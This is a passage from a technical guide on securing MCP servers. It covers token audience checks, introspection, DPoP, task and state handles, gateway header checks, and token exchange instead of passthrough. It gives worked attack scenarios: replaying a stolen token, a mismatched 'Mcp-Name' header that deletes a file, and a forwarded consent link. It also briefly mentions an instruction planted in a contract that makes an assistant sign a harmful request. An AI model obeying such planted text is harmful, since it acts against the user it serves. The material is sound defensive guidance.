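| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | A current key of the authorization server | Passes | Passes |
| Issuer | `https://auth.example.com` | Passes | Passes |
| Audience | `https://mcp.example.com` | Passes | Fails |
| Expiry | Later than 09:20 | Passes (10:00) | Would pass (10:00) |
| Scope | `files:read` | Passes | Would pass |
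| Object | Ana may open this contract | Passes | Would pass |

The stolen token is genuine, current and Ana's own, so only the audience check stops the thief. The server answers:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="invalid_token",
                         error_description="Token was not issued for this server",
                         resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
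```

A forged or expired token gets the same status. If a valid token lacks the scope for a tool, the server sends the 403 with `insufficient_scope` that starts step-up authorization. A file that Ana may not open calls for a plain 403:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12, "error": {"code": -32000, "message": "Access denied"}}
```

This response should not contain `insufficient_scope`, because no further scope would open the file and the assistant would send Ana to a consent page unnecessarily. If the file's existence is confidential, the server can answer as it would for a file that does not exist.

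### Comparing audience values

The `aud` claim can be a single string or a list, and one matching entry is enough. Comparing character by character is safest, and Zuplo recommends it when tracing a rejected token. Some servers match hierarchically instead. For instance, the example verifier in MCP's Python SDK can accept a token whose audience is a prefix of the server's address. This is convenient when one team has many paths on a host, but unsafe when different teams run MCP servers under the same host name, because a token for the parent address would work at all of them.

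Developers who use the official TypeScript SDK may have no audience check. KIberblick reports that versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package accepted tokens issued for other services. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 add a check but leave it off by default. To turn it on, a developer has to pass `expectedResource` to `requireBearerAuth()` and also return the token's audience as `AuthInfo.resource` from `verifyAccessToken()`. If the developer makes only the first change, the server answers every request with 401. If the developer installs the update but makes neither change, the server appears to work normally but still accepts the backup program's token.

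### When the authorization server ignores the resource parameter

An older login product may ignore the `resource` parameter and issue a token with a different `aud` or none, which leaves the MCP server without a usable audience to check. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server must then either reject the token or verify in some other way that the token was meant for it.

The operator of the authorization server can often fix the problem in its settings by defining the files server as an API and attaching its address to its scopes. The operator can also run a separate issuer that serves only this MCP server, so that checking the issuer also establishes the audience. A scope name that no other service uses, such as `mcp-files:read`, gives weaker protection. A token that also contains `calendar:read` works at both services, so whoever breaks into the files server can use it on Ana's calendar.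 If the operator can do none of this, the files server needs a different authorization server. Switching off the audience check gets the connection working, but the files server then can't distinguish the assistant's token from the backup program's.

Checking `aud` also works only if the authorization server sets it correctly. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-p2fr-6hmx-4528* (2026) describes a flaw in the OAuth provider package of Better Auth, a login library. After an ordinary login, a client could ask the token endpoint for an audience that the user's grant never covered. The library checked only that the audience was on the operator's list of valid ones. A calendar application that Ana had approved could therefore have obtained a token addressed to the files server. ZITADEL, which makes an authorization server, warns in its *Security Best Practices* that relying on `aud` alone is insecure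 with its tokens, and points developers to roles, scopes and introspection as well.

### Local checking and introspection

With introspection, defined in RFC 7662, the files server queries the authorization server about the token. Opaque tokens require introspection, and many authorization servers also support it for JWTs.

```http
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Basic <the files server's own credentials>
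Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=r8Jx41vQ...

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "active": true,
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

The value `"active": true` means that the authorization server issued the token and that the token has neither expired nor been revoked, so the files server doesn't need to check the signature. It still has to check the audience and scope and look up the file.

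Introspection makes revocation take effect quickly. Suppose Ana's token runs from 09:00 to 10:00, and an administrator revokes it at 09:05 because someone has stolen her laptop. A server that checks only the signature and the claims will accept the token for another 55 minutes. The drawback of introspection is that its queries add traffic. The table assumes 1,000 users who each make 200 requests an hour, and it counts both token renewals and introspection queries.

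| Method | How long the token works after 09:05 | Requests to the authorization server per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local check, 60-minute tokens | 55 minutes | 1,000 |
| Local check, 10-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
| Introspection, answers kept for 60 seconds | Up to 1 minute | Up to 61,000 |
| Introspection on every request | Until the next request | 201,000 |

Ten-minute tokens remove most of the delay and add little traffic. The administrator must also revoke the refresh token, or the thief can use it to get new ones. A server can also combine the methods, using a local check for `read_file` and introspection before `delete_file`. Introspection makes the files server dependent on the authorization server's uptime. If the authorization server doesn't answer, the files server has to refuse the request, or an attacker could get in by overloading the authorization server.

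Code that reads the answer can also fail. Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases, rejected a token only if the `active` field was present and false, so it accepted tokens when the field was missing. OSV's *CVE-2026-11717* (2026) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10. A companion record, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11718*, describes the same code skipping the issuer check when the answer omitted `iss`, so tokens from an unintended identity provider could pass. RFC 7662 requires `active`, so a server should treat a missing `active` as false. The RFC makes `iss` optional, so a server should accept an answer without it only if it knows that the address it queried handles tokens from a single trusted issuer.

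### Binding a token to a key

None of these checks stops a thief who has copied the assistant's own token, so MCP's maintainers are working on proof of possession. Their method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as *RFC 9449* in 2023. The standard cites Heartbleed and other software flaws that leaked bearer tokens despite the usual protections, as well as publicly reported thefts of tokens from OAuth systems.

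The assistant first creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it asks for a token, it proves to the authorization server that it holds that key, and the authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the token. For each request the assistant then signs a small fresh JWT, the proof, and sends it in a `DPoP` header next to the token. The proof's header contains the public key, and its payload could be:

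```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.example.com/",
  "iat": 1796116800,
  "jti": "e1j3VbKic8",
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The files server verifies the signature on the proof and checks that the key's hash matches the one in the token. It also checks that the proof's method, address and token hash match the request, and rejects a proof that is old or whose `jti` it has already seen. A token copied from a log is therefore useless without the private key. A hostile server cannot reuse the assistant's proof at another server, because the proof is valid for only one address.

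The `jti` check is especially important for MCP because MCP sends its calls as POST requests to a single address, and a DPoP proof does not cover the request body. Someone who captured a fresh proof and its token could attach both to a different tool call, and a server that kept no record of used proofs would accept it. DPoP also does not protect against malware that can use the key on Ana's laptop, or against an instruction planted in a contract, because the real assistant then signs the harmful request.

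With mutual TLS, the other established method, the client presents a certificate when it connects, and the server compares the certificate's hash with the hash in the token. This suits automated jobs in a data centre, where administrators already distribute certificates. If a gateway terminates the encrypted connection, it has to pass the certificate details securely to the MCP server.

The July 2026 revision lists neither DPoP nor mutual TLS among the standards it builds on. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026) reports that SEP-1932, the proposal to add DPoP, was in conformance testing on 2 July. The MCP roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, still lists finalizing the DPoP specification as work for a group that is only now forming, and has no entry for mutual TLS. A company that controls the client, the authorization server and the MCP server can use either method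 today as a private addition. A public server that requires one will shut out most clients.

### State handles

Until the July 2026 revision removed sessions, an MCP server could store data under a connection's session ID. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that removing sessions moved enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and their developers. But developers already had this work when sessions existed. MCP's Python SDK served a session to anyone who sent its ID, regardless of whose bearer token came with the request (GitLab Advisory Database, *CVE-2026-52869*, 2026).

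A server that needs to remember something between requests now creates a state handle, an identifier that it returns in a tool result and receives back as an ordinary argument. Ana's assistant might start a search through 4,000 contracts and get the handle `s-91c4e7`, which it sends with each request for the next page of results. The handle passes through the model's context, so it can end up in chat transcripts and logs. If a colleague with a valid token of his own sends Ana's handle, every check on the token succeeds. Under Model Context Protocol's guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and should store the state under the user's identity and the handle together. The identity has to come from the verified token:

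```python
def load_state(token, handle):
    owner = (token["iss"], token["sub"])
    state = store.get((owner, handle))
    if state is None:
        raise NotFound()
    return state
```

The colleague's request leads to a different storage key and finds nothing. The key includes the issuer because `sub` is unique only within one issuer. It leaves out `client_id` because everyone who uses the same assistant shares that value. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* makes the same point about the Python SDK. Version 1.27.2 fixes the session flaw, but where many users share one OAuth client, the developer's token verifier must also copy `sub` into the SDK's `subject` field. Otherwise the SDK separates clients but not the users who share one.

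Some servers avoid storing state by giving it to the client to keep. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a report by the network company Akamai, which warns that attackers can alter this state to take over a workflow or reach other people's data. The server should therefore sign the state together with the user's identity and an expiry time, and check the signature, user and expiry time when the state comes back. Akamai gives a similar warning about `_meta`, the part of each request where the client now gives its protocol version and capabilities. The client writes these values, so they should never determine what Ana may do.

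A server can pass all these tests and still deliver the answer to the wrong person. Each TypeScript SDK client numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the server matches answers to requests by number. According to KIberblick, if two clients shared one server or transport object in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0, the SDK could send one client's answer to the other. The README examples for four official middleware packages recommended this arrangement. Version 2.3.0 prevents this sharing, so an affected server stops working after the update until its developers create separate objects for each request or session.

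### Task identifiers and the missing requirement

Under the optional Tasks extension, the files server can answer a slow call with a `taskId`, which the assistant later uses to request the result. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the security company Mindgard, found that the text published with the July revision never requires the server to check who is asking. Without that check, anyone who holds the `taskId` can read the full result, subscribe to updates, answer questions the task has raised, or cancel the task.

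The accepted proposal for the extension, SEP-2663, included the requirement: "Servers MUST perform authentication and authorization checks on each task-related request". The published text repeats the proposal's other three security points word for word but omits this one. Mindgard traced the sentence through the repository and found that the specification file had never contained it. The maintainers' conformance suite lists the rule but does not test it, because a test that only observes messages cannot show whether a server has checked ownership. The suite does not test the rule on unguessable task IDs for much the same reason, yet that rule is in the published text. Mindgard concludes that someone dropped the sentence by accident, and the evidence supports this.

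Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) lists a report to the maintainers on 30 July and publication on 20 August, but no fix. The November roadmap calls for further work on Tasks, with the goal of moving the extension into the core protocol, and does not mention the omission. It is unconfirmed whether the maintainers have since restored the sentence, so anyone building on the extension should check its current text.

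The core rules partly fill the gap by requiring servers to ensure that no data goes to unauthorized parties, although Mindgard interprets that clause as a rule about token audience. A task ID is a state handle, and the security guidance forbids treating possession of a state handle as authentication. However, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* allows a server to use task IDs "as bearer tokens" for its stored state, which conflicts with the guidance if the server has users. The permission makes sense for an anonymous server, which has no identity to attach to a task, and Model Context Protocol's proposal acknowledges that the task ID is then the only protection.

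The Python and TypeScript SDKs both made this mistake in their support for the earlier, experimental version of tasks. SecureLayer7 lists missing authorization in the Python SDK's task handlers, with a severity of 7.6. In the TypeScript SDK, versions 1.24.0 to 1.31.0 did not bind tasks to the session that created them.

Relying on the secrecy of a task ID is risky because the extension requires clients to copy the ID into the `Mcp-Name` header so that load balancers can route the request, and load balancers often log headers. The rule that IDs need "sufficient entropy" sets no minimum length. Nothing links a task's lifetime to the token's, so a result can remain available after an administrator has revoked the access that produced it.

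The ownership check shown above works for tasks too, and it has to cover subscriptions and cancellations as well as reads. A server can avoid revealing which task IDs exist by returning the "Task not found" error both when a task doesn't exist and when it belongs to someone else, as Mindgard recommends. Mindgard also objects that the extension defines no error for the second case, but its claim that even careful developers therefore can't avoid revealing which IDs exist is overstated.

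### Gateways that read headers

The July revision also requires clients to repeat the method and the tool name in HTTP headers, so a gateway can apply rules without parsing the message. A company might let all staff use `read_file` and only administrators use `delete_file`. An attacker with an ordinary member's token can then send a request in which the two places disagree:

```http
POST / HTTP/1.1
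Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "contracts/acme.pdf"}}}
```

The gateway reads `read_file` in the header and lets the request through. If the files server acts on the body without checking the header, it deletes the contract. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the header and body duplicate information, and servers have to cross-validate the two. The files server should compare them before it runs anything and answer a mismatch with 400 Bad Request. It should also check the token for the scope required by the tool it is about to run. A token with only `files:read` would then fail for this request even without the comparison.

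A server built for an earlier revision ignores these headers, so a gateway in front of it has to read the body itself. The same applies when a gateway serves a mix of revisions and its operators may not know which one each server follows.

Some gateways validate the token, remove it and pass the user's name on in a header. The files server cannot check the token itself, and anyone who reaches the server directly can write "Ana" in that header. The server therefore needs to accept connections only from the gateway and verify that they come from it, for example with mutual TLS. A gateway that passes the original token through unchanged avoids the problem, as long as the token's audience is the files server.

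### Where a policy engine fits

The last check, whether this user may access this object, is the only check for which MCP gives no procedure. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) lists per-request authorization among the things the July revision leaves to operators. Babeanu's *The missing piece in MCP Authorization* explains why the authorization server cannot make this check in advance. The server issues the token before anyone knows which tools the model will choose or which documents those tools will access, so it can grant only broad permissions.

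Babeanu's solution separates enforcement from decision. Code in front of each tool, the policy enforcement point, intercepts the call and asks a rules engine, the policy decision point. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines the format of the question:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "ana-4821" },
  "action": { "name": "can_read" },
  "resource": { "type": "document", "id": "acme-2024" }
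}
```

The engine returns `{"decision": true}` or `{"decision": false}`. The subject comes from the token, so this step has to follow the token checks. The resource comes from the tool's arguments. For a search through thousands of contracts, AuthZEN also has a query that lists the documents Ana can read, and the tool returns only those.

An engine can make finer distinctions than scopes can. The scope `files:write` covers both `save_file` and `delete_file`, but a rule can forbid deleting contracts under legal hold, or allow deletion only when the client is not an AI assistant. These rules use facts that can change while a token is valid. If Ana moves to another department at 09:30, the engine can refuse her next request even though her token and its scopes are valid until 10:00.

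A small server can verify each request by looking up the file's owner in its own table, so Babeanu goes too far in considering an external engine the only real way to do this. An engine is useful when many servers have to follow the same rules, or when auditors want the rules in one place. It also adds a service that has to be available, because the tool must refuse the call if no decision arrives.

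The engine also has to check its own callers' tokens. OpenFGA, an open-source engine, skipped audience validation when its operator had not configured an audience, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-55689* (2026). If one identity provider served several services, a caller could authenticate to OpenFGA with a token issued for any of them.

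## How an MCP server calls other services without forwarding the client's token

After the files server checks Ana's token, it also needs a credential to fetch the contract from the storage API. MCP forbids copying the `Authorization` header from the incoming request to the outgoing one, although a developer can get the call working that way with one line of code. MCP doesn't prescribe a replacement, and according to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), most production systems still use improvised solutions for this step.

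### What token passthrough means

Token passthrough is the Model Context Protocol's term for the shortcut in which a server accepts a token without checking that the authorization server issued it for that server, and then forwards it to a downstream service. A server can have either fault without the other. If the files server skips the audience check but uses its own credential for storage, a thief can read contracts with a token stolen from another service. If it checks the audience and then forwards Ana's token, the storage API receives a credential that was meant only for the files server.

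Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules, an MCP server must accept only tokens meant for it and "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". To call a downstream service, the server uses a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

The storage API should refuse a token addressed to the files server, so forwarding works only if someone weakens an audience check. The company could switch off that check or put both addresses in every token. It could also try to have the assistant request a storage token and make the files server accept it. But as Logto's *How an MCP server calls your API on behalf of users* points out, MCP clients have no standard way to request a storage token here, because they request a token for the server named in the metadata.

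### The damage in Ana's case

Suppose the storage API accepts connections only from inside the company's network, while the files server is public. A thief outside the network has stolen the backup program's token, which has the storage API as its audience. The thief can't reach the API directly, but if the files server accepts and forwards any token from the company's authorization server, the thief can send the token there. The storage API accepts the token because it is genuine and has the right audience, and the files server returns the contracts to the thief.

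Forwarding also makes the assistant's token more useful to a thief. If the storage API accepts that token, anyone who steals it and can reach the API can bypass the files server. Suppose the files server limits each user to 200 requests an hour and has no tool for bulk downloads. The thief can ignore both restrictions and export all 4,000 contracts. Logto proposes a test: if the client's token leaks, the attacker should be able to use only the MCP server's tools, within the user's permissions.

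The storage API's log becomes misleading as well:

```text
09:20:14  GET /contracts/acme-2024
          user=ana-4821  client=https://assistant.example/client.json
```

The files server made this request, but the entry lists only Ana and the assistant. If a bug in the files server opened the wrong contracts, an investigator would start by checking the assistant instead. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) adds that passthrough lets an attacker replay the token at every server in a chain.

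These harms follow from how the tokens work, but there is little public evidence that they have occurred. PolicyLayer knows of no public incident in which a named victim lost data because an MCP server accepted a token meant for another service. That is weak reassurance, because forwarding also removes the log entries that would reveal such an incident.

### The case for forwarding

People who forward tokens usually want the downstream service to know who the user is. On the user forum for Apollo GraphQL, which makes software for querying APIs, one customer complained in the thread *Any roadmap to support authorization headers soon?* that being unable to pass the headers on "really torpedoes all the great work" done on the product.

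Apollo's MCP server now forwards validated tokens by default. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* explains that many companies' APIs use the user and tenant in the original header to filter data. The page acknowledges the confused deputy risk and announces plans for token exchange or separate login flows. Customers can turn forwarding off with `disable_auth_token_passthrough: true`. Apollo GraphQL's *Best Practices* advises customers to avoid token passthrough, which is hard to reconcile with the default.

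*MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) gives the fullest defence of forwarding the client's token. API gateways routinely check a token's issuer, audience and expiry and then pass it on, so peteski22 argues that validation provides the security and a ban on forwarding adds nothing. peteski22 also asks why companies that trust an MCP server with their users' data shouldn't trust it with a short-lived token.

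The comparison with gateways is weaker than it looks because the files server is a service in its own right, with its own tools and limits. A gateway normally stands in front of an API and forwards tokens issued for that API. In peteski22's sample code, the server checks that the token's audience is the downstream API, so it deliberately accepts a token meant for another service.

The ban on forwarding the client's token does little against an attacker who controls the files server, because the attacker could exchange Ana's token for a storage token anyway. The authorization server would at least have a record of the exchanges and could refuse further ones. The ban's main benefit is that the storage API won't accept the token stored on Ana's laptop.

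The other reasons for forwarding are mostly practical:

- **One company owns both services.** No outside company receives the token, which removes one risk. A stolen token still bypasses the files server's limits, and the log is still misleading.
- **The user's identity reaches the API.** This is a good reason not to use a shared service account. Token exchange also preserves the user's identity.
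- **Forwarding is faster.** An exchange adds a request to the authorization server. If 1,000 users each make 200 calls an hour, exchanging a token for every call means 200,000 extra requests. If the server reuses each new token for five minutes, the maximum is 12,000.
- **Automated jobs can't open a browser.** peteski22 also notes that company networks often block outside login pages. Both points count against consent pages, but neither token exchange nor a service account needs a browser.
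- **The authorization server can't exchange tokens.** This is the hardest objection to answer, because the company may have to replace a product or ask every user for a separate consent.

#### When a shared audience is defensible

If a company can't yet exchange tokens, its authorization server can issue a token for both services:

```json
"aud": ["https://mcp.example.com", "https://api.storage.example"]
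```

Each service can then check the token for its own address. This fixes the audience problem, but forwarding the token still breaks the July 2026 rule, which requires a separate token for the downstream service. Forwarding is defensible as a temporary measure if one operator runs both services and the storage API enforces its own access rules and rate limits. The token should also be short-lived, and its scopes should give no more access at the storage API than the files server's tools do. If another company runs the downstream service, the token should not be forwarded, because that company could use every token it receives to call the MCP server.

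A sample configuration in Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* lists the addresses of both the API and the MCP server as accepted audiences. A token has to match only one of them, so the MCP server will accept a token issued for the API alone. An operator whose tokens contain both addresses can prevent this by listing only the MCP server's address.

Shared tokens also get harder to remove as more clients depend on them. *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, a design record from a project that connects MCP to the Nextcloud file platform, records the decision to remove passthrough entirely. The project's developers accepted breaking changes because the OAuth integration was still experimental.

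### Choosing an alternative

The choice depends mainly on who issues tokens for the downstream service and whether a user is involved.

| Situation | Method | What the MCP server has to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authorization server can issue tokens for both services | Token exchange | Its own client credential |
| Another company issues the downstream tokens, and the user can consent | Separate consent, in advance or through URL-mode elicitation | Tokens for each user and service |
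| No user is involved, or all callers may see the same data | Service account | One credential for all calls |

### Token exchange, step by step

In token exchange, the files server trades Ana's token for a new one that works at the storage API. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard known as RFC 8693, define the request and the response. Before the exchange, the files server holds Ana's token, which it has already checked. These are the claims that matter here:

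```json
{
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

The operator has registered the files server as a client of the authorization server, under the name `files-server`. The files server also has a token of its own, which it obtained with client credentials and which identifies it as the party that will act. At 09:20 UTC it sends both tokens (with line breaks added for reading):

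```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic <the files server's client ID and secret>

grant_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Agrant-type%3Atoken-exchange
&scope=files%3Aread
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fapi.storage.example
&subject_token=<Ana's token>
&subject_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
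&actor_token=<the files server's own token>
&actor_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
```

The `subject_token` represents the user, and the `actor_token` represents the party acting for her. The `resource` value names the service where the files server will use the new token. The authorization server authenticates the files server, validates both tokens and applies its policy. It then responds:

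```json
{
  "access_token": "eyJhbGciOi...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

Decoded, the new token's payload is:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://api.storage.example",
  "iat": 1796116800,
  "exp": 1796117100,
  "client_id": "files-server",
  "scope": "files:read",
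  "act": { "sub": "files-server" }
}
```

The new token's subject is still Ana, so the storage API can apply her access rights. The audience is now the storage API, and the `act` claim names the files server as the current actor. The token no longer names the assistant, although an authorization server can record earlier actors in nested `act` claims, which matter when a task passes through several agents. The files server sends the token to the storage API and never gives it to the assistant.

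#### What the authorization server has to check

RFC 8693 leaves much of the policy to each authorization server. It allows exchanges without client authentication, but warns that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others. The authorization server should therefore authenticate the files server and confirm that the subject token names the files server as its audience. Otherwise, the files server could exchange a token stolen from the calendar. The authorization server also needs a rule about which services the files server may call for users and with which scopes, so that a token for reading can't be exchanged for one that allows deleting. A `may_act` claim in the user's token can name a party allowed to act for her.

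Logto's own MCP server shows why the service's credential must not be enough by itself. The server first validates the user's token, then sends it to a dedicated endpoint along with a token that identifies the server. The endpoint takes the user's identity from the verified user token and has no field for naming a different user. It returns a single-use credential, which the MCP server exchanges for a token to call the business API. If the endpoint accepted any user ID, someone who stole the server's credential could impersonate every customer.

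Token exchange also solves a problem specific to Logto, whose users can belong to several customer organizations and have a different role in each. The user chooses an organization during the conversation, and the MCP server requests a token for that organization.

#### Expiry and caching

An exchange normally leaves the original token valid and doesn't link the new token to it. If an administrator revokes Ana's token at 09:21, the storage token may still work until 09:25. The storage token's five-minute lifetime limits this delay, and the standard's example uses a token that lasts one minute.

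If the files server caches exchanged tokens, it should index them by the user's issuer and subject, the client, the downstream service and the scopes. A cache indexed only by the service's address would return Ana's token for the next user's request.

Several large organizations use or recommend token exchange. According to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, Uber published an agent architecture in May 2026 in which every call between agents involves a token exchange based on RFC 8693. Amazon Web Services had made a similar feature generally available in April. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange for companies' use of MCP.

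### Delegation, impersonation and the audit log

The `act` claim makes the worked example a case of delegation. The files server keeps its own identity, and the token shows the storage API that the server is acting for Ana. With impersonation, the new token would identify only Ana, and the storage API would treat the request as if she had made it.

The files server gets an impersonation token by leaving out `actor_token` and `actor_token_type`. The new token has the same subject, audience and scope but no `act` claim. The table shows what the storage API can log for each way the files server can make the call.

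| Method | User (`sub`) | OAuth client (`client_id`) | Actor (`act`) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwarded token | Ana | The assistant | None |
| Exchange with impersonation | Ana | The files server, if the claim is present | None |
| Exchange with delegation | Ana | The files server, if the claim is present | The files server |
| Service account | The files server | The files server | None |

Suppose someone deletes a contract and Ana says she didn't do it. After an impersonation exchange, a log that records only users shows just Ana's name. After a delegation exchange, a log can also record that the files server deleted the contract on her behalf. An investigator can then check the files server's own log for the tool call and the client that made it. The storage API can also use this distinction in its access rules, for example to let Ana delete contracts herself but not through the files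 server.

A `client_id` claim can reveal the intermediary even without `act`, but it is a poor substitute. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that it identifies a client registration, which several agents can share. McGuinness also finds that different kinds of token represent actors inconsistently. The draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, would require an issuer next to the actor's name, because `files-server` could mean different programs at two companies.

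Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether to name both parties in the new token. RFC 8693 isn't entirely clear about whether delegation is possible without an actor token. Its appendix describes this as impossible, but in an earlier example the authorization server notes the actor when one service exchanges another's token. A developer should decode a token issued by the product in use, check it for the `act` claim, and make sure the storage API logs that claim.

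### Separate consent and URL-mode elicitation

Token exchange doesn't help if the downstream service doesn't accept tokens from the company's authorization server. Suppose the company signs its contracts through an outside service at https://sign.example, and the files server has a `signature_status` tool that looks up who has signed. The signing service has its own accounts and issues its own tokens. Ana therefore has to log in there through ordinary OAuth and authorize the files server as a client. The files server stores the resulting tokens and uses them for her later requests.

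Ana could do this in advance on a settings page, which requires no special support from the assistant. With elicitation, the files server can instead ask her when she first needs the tool. Elicitation is MCP's method for requesting information from the user during a call, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the answers pass through the client, so servers must not use it for passwords, API keys or access tokens. In URL mode, the user opens a web page outside the client. The files server could send this request:

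```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
    "url": "https://mcp.example.com/connect?request=7f3a91",
    "message": "Connect your signing account to see who has signed."
  }
}
```

The procedure then works as follows:

1. The files server finds that it has no signing token for Ana. It sends the request above inside an `InputRequiredResult`, along with `requestState`, a string that the assistant must return.
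2. The assistant shows Ana the full address. If she agrees, it opens the page in a browser whose contents neither the application nor the model can read.
3. The files server's page checks that the person in the browser is Ana and redirects her to the signing service.
4. Ana logs in there and consents. The signing service redirects her browser to the files server with a code, which the files server exchanges for tokens.
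5. The assistant repeats the tool call with `"action": "accept"` and the `requestState`. The files server finds Ana's stored token and calls the signing service.

The `accept` value means only that Ana agreed to open the page. The assistant may repeat the call before she finishes, and the files server can then wait or ask again. The assistant keeps the same token throughout and never receives the signing service's tokens. The Model Context Protocol forbids an MCP server from using URL mode to authorize users' access to the server itself.

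A page of this kind can also ask for an API key if the downstream service doesn't support OAuth.

#### The user who opens the link

The identity check in step 3 prevents an account takeover. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben calls `signature_status` and receives a connection link. He sends it to Ana, who opens it, recognizes the files server and connects her signing account. If the files server doesn't check that the same person started and completed the login, it stores Ana's tokens under Ben's name. Ben can then read her signing account through the tool.

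An unguessable link doesn't prevent this, because Ben received the link legitimately. The link must first lead to a page on the files server that checks whether the user in the browser session is the user whose token started the request. The page can do this by comparing the `sub` claims from the company's authorization server. If they differ, the page stops before it contacts the signing service.

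#### Changes in July 2026

The November 2025 revision introduced URL mode. Each request carried an `elicitationId`, and the server could notify the client when the user had finished. The July 2026 revision removed both the identifier and the notification, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. The client now learns the result by repeating the call, and a server that must recognise the earlier request puts its own identifier in `requestState`.

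Developers who used the old identifier for security have more to change. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* found that the documentation for the C# and Go SDKs passed `elicitationId` to the outside login service as the OAuth `state` value, which protects the callback from forged responses. The files server now has to generate its own random `state`, store it with Ana's identity and check it when the browser returns. If `requestState` contains data about the pending authorization, the server should sign it, as it should any state the client holds for it.

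The July revision also lets servers send elicitation requests only while processing a request from the client. This prevents a server from showing Ana a login prompt when she isn't using that server.

URL mode works only with clients that declare support for it, which they do in every request. An empty `elicitation` entry means the client supports only forms. Vercel finds that, in practice, the mode developers can use depends on client support. A server for many different clients should therefore keep the settings page as a fallback.

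### Stored tokens

Separate consent leaves the MCP server with a database of tokens that would be valuable to an attacker. If 1,000 employees each connect three services, the files server holds tokens for 3,000 accounts, including many refresh tokens that work for weeks or months. An attacker who copies the database and can decrypt it may be able to use those accounts without contacting the files server again. With token exchange, the files server would hold only its own credential and a few short-lived tokens.

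The Model Context Protocol requires the server to store tokens securely and tie each one to a user. In practice, the operator should encrypt the tokens, keep the encryption key in a separate system, request the narrowest scopes available and keep tokens out of logs. When Ana disconnects a service or leaves the company, the files server should delete its copies of her tokens and also revoke them with the outside service, because a stolen copy would otherwise continue to work.

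The July revision may increase the number of secrets that servers hold. It deprecates sampling, which let servers request text from the client's language model. Descope notes that servers using the replacement, a direct connection to a model provider, need their own credentials for that provider.

### Service accounts

With a service account, the files server calls the storage API under its own identity, whichever user made the request. According to tianpan.co, this is the most common arrangement because it is the easiest. It suits the nightly job that looks for expiring contracts, as well as data that every caller may see, such as a public product catalogue.

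A shared account is riskier when users have different rights. To serve everyone, the account must be able to read every contract that any user may open. The storage API can't distinguish Ana from Ben, so the files server has to check the user's rights before every call. If a developer forgets that check in one tool, Ben can read everything the account can. Logto rejected this design for its MCP server because the account's permissions had no connection to the user's.

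Some older databases offer no alternative to a service account. For these, Stack Overflow advises letting the user's identity influence every downstream decision. The files server could use separate accounts for ordinary staff and administrators, or add Ana's verified identity to each query so that the database returns only her rows. It should also log her identity and the client with each call, because the downstream log will show only the service account.

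A fixed credential can belong to a single user. In the configurations that peteski22 collected in 2025, the official MCP servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe all received a credential when they started. GitHub's server used a personal access token, so a local copy that Ana starts with her own token acts only for her. If the company ran the same server at a public address with her token, every caller would have her access.

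In June 2026, the e-commerce software company commercetools removed a related risk from its Commerce MCP server. According to commercetools (2026), the server had used its own preconfigured token for remote requests without an `Authorization` header, so callers could get the server's access without sending a credential. The new version answers such requests with a 401.

Products that combine many MCP servers can also make it easy to overlook a switch to a shared credential. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) describes how automated agents can connect through a portal without a browser. The operator turns off "Require user auth" for each linked server, and the portal then uses an administrator's credential instead of a separate grant for each user. If people also use a server, the operator should first check whether their requests will run with the administrator's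 credential too.

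## Confused deputy attacks: skipped consent and hostile instructions

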